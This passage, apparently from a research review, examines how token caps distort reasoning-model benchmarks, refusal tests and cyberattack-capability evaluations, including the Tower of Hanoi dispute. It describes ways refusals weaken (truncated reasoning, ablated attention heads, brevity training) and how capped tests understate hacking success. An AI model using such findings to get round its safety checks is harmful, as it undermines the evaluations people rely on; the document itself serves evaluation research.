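This is reassuring only for models that behave the same way. GPT-OSS-20B refuses more as it reasons, so cutting its reasoning short makes it refuse less. The test also used only the closing token, whereas many systems add the beginning of an answer too, which could itself affect refusals.

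The refusal score may partly measure whether a topic is harmful, because all the refusals used to train the classifier were responses to harmful requests, while all the other responses came from ordinary conversations. But the drop in the score does seem to affect behaviour. Yin and colleagues identified the attention heads, small parts of the model's attention steps, that lowered the score most. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful responses below 10%.

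Yang and colleagues found that the refusal signal dropped at a different point, the first generated token, in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, including two that Yin and colleagues also studied. They measured the signal differently, using internal patterns taken from related models without reasoning training. The size of the drop varied widely. On their scale, it was 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Because the two papers measure different signals, neither drop can be taken as the exact moment when a model's refusal or compliance is determined.

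### Reasoning made brief by training

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares short and long safety reasoning. In one example, a user asks about ricin, a deadly poison. In the short trace, the model identifies the danger, notes that helping would conflict with its responsibility to promote safety, and refuses. In the long trace, it also checks the request against a list of unsafe categories before refusing. The paper concludes that a well-constructed short trace can be as safe as a long one, and that extra length mainly adds detail to the explanation.

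Those short traces include a safety check. Training that rewards brevity on maths problems doesn't reward keeping the check, because maths problems contain nothing to refuse. The maths tests used for AnytimeReasoner and BACR can't show whether the check remains after such training. To find out, a developer would have to test the model on harmful and harmless requests before and after the training, at each budget it will run with. This is worth doing even when the training data look harmless, since ordinary reasoning examples doubled the 3B model's rate of harmful responses in the Qwen2.5 results.

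## Benchmark and safety test results distorted by token caps

If a test marks unfinished responses as wrong, its score doesn't distinguish problems the model can't solve from problems it didn't have enough tokens to finish. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems right and 10 wrong, and reaches the token cap on the other 50. A reader who sees only "40%" may conclude that the model can't solve 60 of the problems, although it gave a wrong answer to only 10.

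The best-known dispute over this error concerns a paper that researchers at Apple published in June 2025.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasingly hard versions. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move within a cap of 64,000 tokens, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

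Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small stacks, but their accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point their reasoning traces also got shorter, although most were well below the cap. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

The cap is an obvious suspect because the solutions are so long. To move n disks, the player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves in total. At about 10 tokens per move, the lists have these lengths:

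| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a cap of 64,000 tokens, a model cannot write out the full list of Tower of Hanoi moves for 13 or more disks. If it writes the list once in its trace and again in its answer, it runs out of tokens at 12 disks. But at 8 disks, the list would fit 25 times.

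The position of the errors also suggests that the cap didn't cause them. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks, within roughly the first 100 of 1,023. A cap leaves the text before the cutoff unchanged, so it can't make a correct early move wrong.

### The reply and its errors

Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a reply with Anthropic's Claude Opus. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the design of the tests, including the output limit. 9to5Mac (2025) reported the token-limit argument as an explanation of the collapse at 8 or more disks. Lawsen later said the reply was meant as obvious satire (quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread*, 2025), but several of its objections were serious.

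The first version assumed that a model writes out all its moves so far after every new move. For M moves, the total is then

10 · (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1)

With 7 disks this comes to 81,280 tokens, so a model writing this way would reach the cap almost exactly where accuracy collapsed. The models actually go straight to the final list, as commenters pointed out, and Lawsen's corrected version puts the limit at 12 to 13 disks. Lawsen also admits there that the original text gave 5 tokens per move while the formula used 10, and that accuracy collapses well before the cap.

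The corrected reply argues instead that models choose to stop because they misjudge how much they can write. It cites an output from someone else's replication in which the model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. In tests by the blogger Sean Goedecke, quoted in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, models similarly decided that hundreds of steps were too many to attempt. This could explain why the traces got shorter, but a few observations don't show how often it happens.

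Abbreviation could also explain some of the early "wrong moves". Apple's program removed comments from each list before checking it. If a model wrote 40 moves, then a comment that the pattern continues, then the last few moves, the checker would probably report an illegal move at position 41. Someone would have to read the failed lists to find out whether this happened.

A small, constant error rate would also produce a steep fall. If each move has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a model gets the whole list right 28% of the time with 7 disks, 8% with 8 disks, and almost never with 10. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the results, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with 10. Random sampling isn't the cause either, because DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 8 disks when it always picked the most probable token, whereas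 it had scored 18.2% there with sampling.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. Writing out the full solution would take five times Apple's token cap, so a score of zero at that size doesn't show whether a model knows the method. Still, the program is a textbook exercise, and a model may know the method without being able to carry it out. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before.

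The reply is most clearly right about another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that some of Apple's cases were unsolvable, yet the models had scored zero on them. Apple's revised paper drops these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. But the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves, so the cap is irrelevant there.

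The cap can therefore explain the failures above 12 disks, which Apple has withdrawn, but not the collapse at 7 to 9 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports this with a later Tower of Hanoi test, in which no response reached the 30,000-token limit. Apple's broader conclusion is harder to defend, because a model can fail to write 255 correct moves if it declines to write them all out or if small errors accumulate, as well as if it reasons poorly. The models in the dispute date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the disk counts at which they failed don't show where current models would fail.

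### Scores and rankings on reasoning benchmarks

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the maximum output length for three reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on three sets of math problems fell as the limit shrank, and the size of the drop varied by model and problem set.

A token cap can change which model ranks higher because it can lower one model's score more than another's. Suppose model A solves 60 problems, all within 4,000 tokens, and model B solves 80, of which 30 take more than 4,000. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, A leads by 60 to 50, but with a cap of 32,000, B leads by 80 to 60. The ranking of Qwen3-8B's two modes on MATH-500 also reverses in this way.

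Published scores often come from tests with very different token caps. Hochlehnert and colleagues list limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens for the same competition, AIME 2024. The lowest limits were for models built on Qwen2.5-Math. When the researchers retested all the models under standardized conditions, they still limited these to 4,096 tokens, so their table also compares some models at unequal caps.

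Some responses that reach a cap would still be wrong with a higher one. In the retests, responses close to the limit were almost always wrong, but long responses that finished were also wrong more often than short ones. A small change in score may also be noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the researchers recommend at least ten runs.

Some token caps were set for older models. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) inherited limits of 200 to 800 tokens from the projects that first used its prompts, and raised them for newer models where necessary to let responses finish. Under the old limits, the scores of a model that writes long traces would mostly have reflected truncation.

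A single cap can also affect models unequally. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of long chains of reasoning steps, capped visible output at 8,192 tokens. The hidden reasoning of models such as o3 didn't count toward the cap, while other models had to fit their reasoning into the visible output. The paper acknowledges that the cap may explain part of the fall in accuracy on the longest problems. The researchers couldn't determine how much because they didn't record how often each model was cut off.

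The best evidence on much larger budgets comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with larger budgets than usual. Summaries replaced older parts of the conversation when it no longer fitted in the context window, and the models could submit answers repeatedly.

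| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
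| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are weak evidence of how much a larger budget helps, since their budgets less than doubled. The HealthBench result is stronger evidence, because a budget 625 times as large barely changed the score.

Part of the gains came from extra attempts. A task with a right-or-wrong answer counted as solved if any submission was right, and in half the runs the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

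### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A token cap that lowers a model's math score understates its ability, and the same error in a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack makes the model look safer than it is.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

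Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each, so the model would succeed roughly 17% of the time in a test capped at 10 million tokens. If a developer's safety rules required stronger protections from 20%, this model would need them if tested at the 50-million cap but not at the 10-million cap.

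McFadyen and colleagues analysed a similar set of 71 hacking challenges with the same limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving when they reached it, though the paper's definition of "still improving" is generous. A model's score has to rise at a rate of at least 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. With five runs per challenge, two successes during that doubling are enough, out of 355 runs.

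The same paper covers The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps and a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of five models were still improving at the limit. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) at a low score and Anthropic's Mythos Preview (the newest) at a high one. AISI had earlier reported that an older version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

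Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a fixed low cap can also hide progress between generations. The cap affects long tasks most. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the number of tokens an agent needs follows a power law in the time the task takes a human expert.

### Why a capped result is a lower bound

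An attacker with more money can run the same model with the same software and let it continue past the cap. Every attack that succeeded within the cap would still succeed, and some unfinished ones might succeed later. The capped success rate is therefore a lower bound on what that attacker could achieve on the same tasks, apart from random variation between runs. This reasoning holds for hacking because a model can't lose a password it has already stolen. It is less reliable for questions where a model may abandon a right answer, as McFadyen and colleagues saw on HealthBench.

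The extra tokens aren't expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. An attacker who makes 50 attempts on a target, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, for about $500. As the CRATER tests showed, repetition helps less when the chance of success varies between tasks, so a useful report would give success rates for individual tasks.

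The bound applies only to the test environment. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack security features that real ones have, so an attack that succeeded in the simulation could fail on a real network.

A low cap can still be the right choice for comparing models. AISI limits runs to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI states that the cap "artificially lowers success rates", so readers know that the result isn't the most the models can do.

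Token caps can also distort refusal tests. If a model reaches the cap while still reasoning about a harmful request, a grader may count the empty answer as safe, even though the model might have given harmful help under a higher cap.

### What a report should disclose

AISI says that some organisations now publish the limits they use, but not consistently. Readers need four pieces of information to interpret a score:

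- The cap, including whether it covers input, hidden reasoning and visible text, and whether it applies to each request or the whole run.
- The share of responses that reached it, for each model and difficulty level.
- How the test scored those responses: as wrong, by extracting an answer from the unfinished text, or by forcing one.
- Results at several budgets.

For example, a report might state that reasoning and answer shared a limit of 32,000 tokens, and that 12% of responses reached this limit and counted as wrong. It might also state that accuracy was 61% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 70% with 16,000 and 74% with 32,000. A reader could then see that accuracy was still rising as the limit increased, and that without a limit it would be between 74% and 86%.

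Limits set in turns or hours must be converted to tokens before they can be compared with token limits. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro correspond to about 16 million tokens, and 3.3 hours on TerminalBench to about 7.3 million. Their paper is inconsistent about which tokens count towards the usual limit for Humanity's Last Exam, giving it as 64,000 total tokens in one place and 64,000 output tokens in another. If the limit covers only output, comparing it with a budget that also counts input overstates the gain.

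Testers should also report how many submissions an agent could make and whether it found out which were correct. For looped models, safety testers should report the number of loops, because a model that refuses a request at full depth may not refuse it with fewer loops.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gets results at several budgets from one set of security-agent runs by applying lower limits after the runs are complete. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with the budget. On a test of defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and used about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models. A single score at the largest budget would not have shown that difference.
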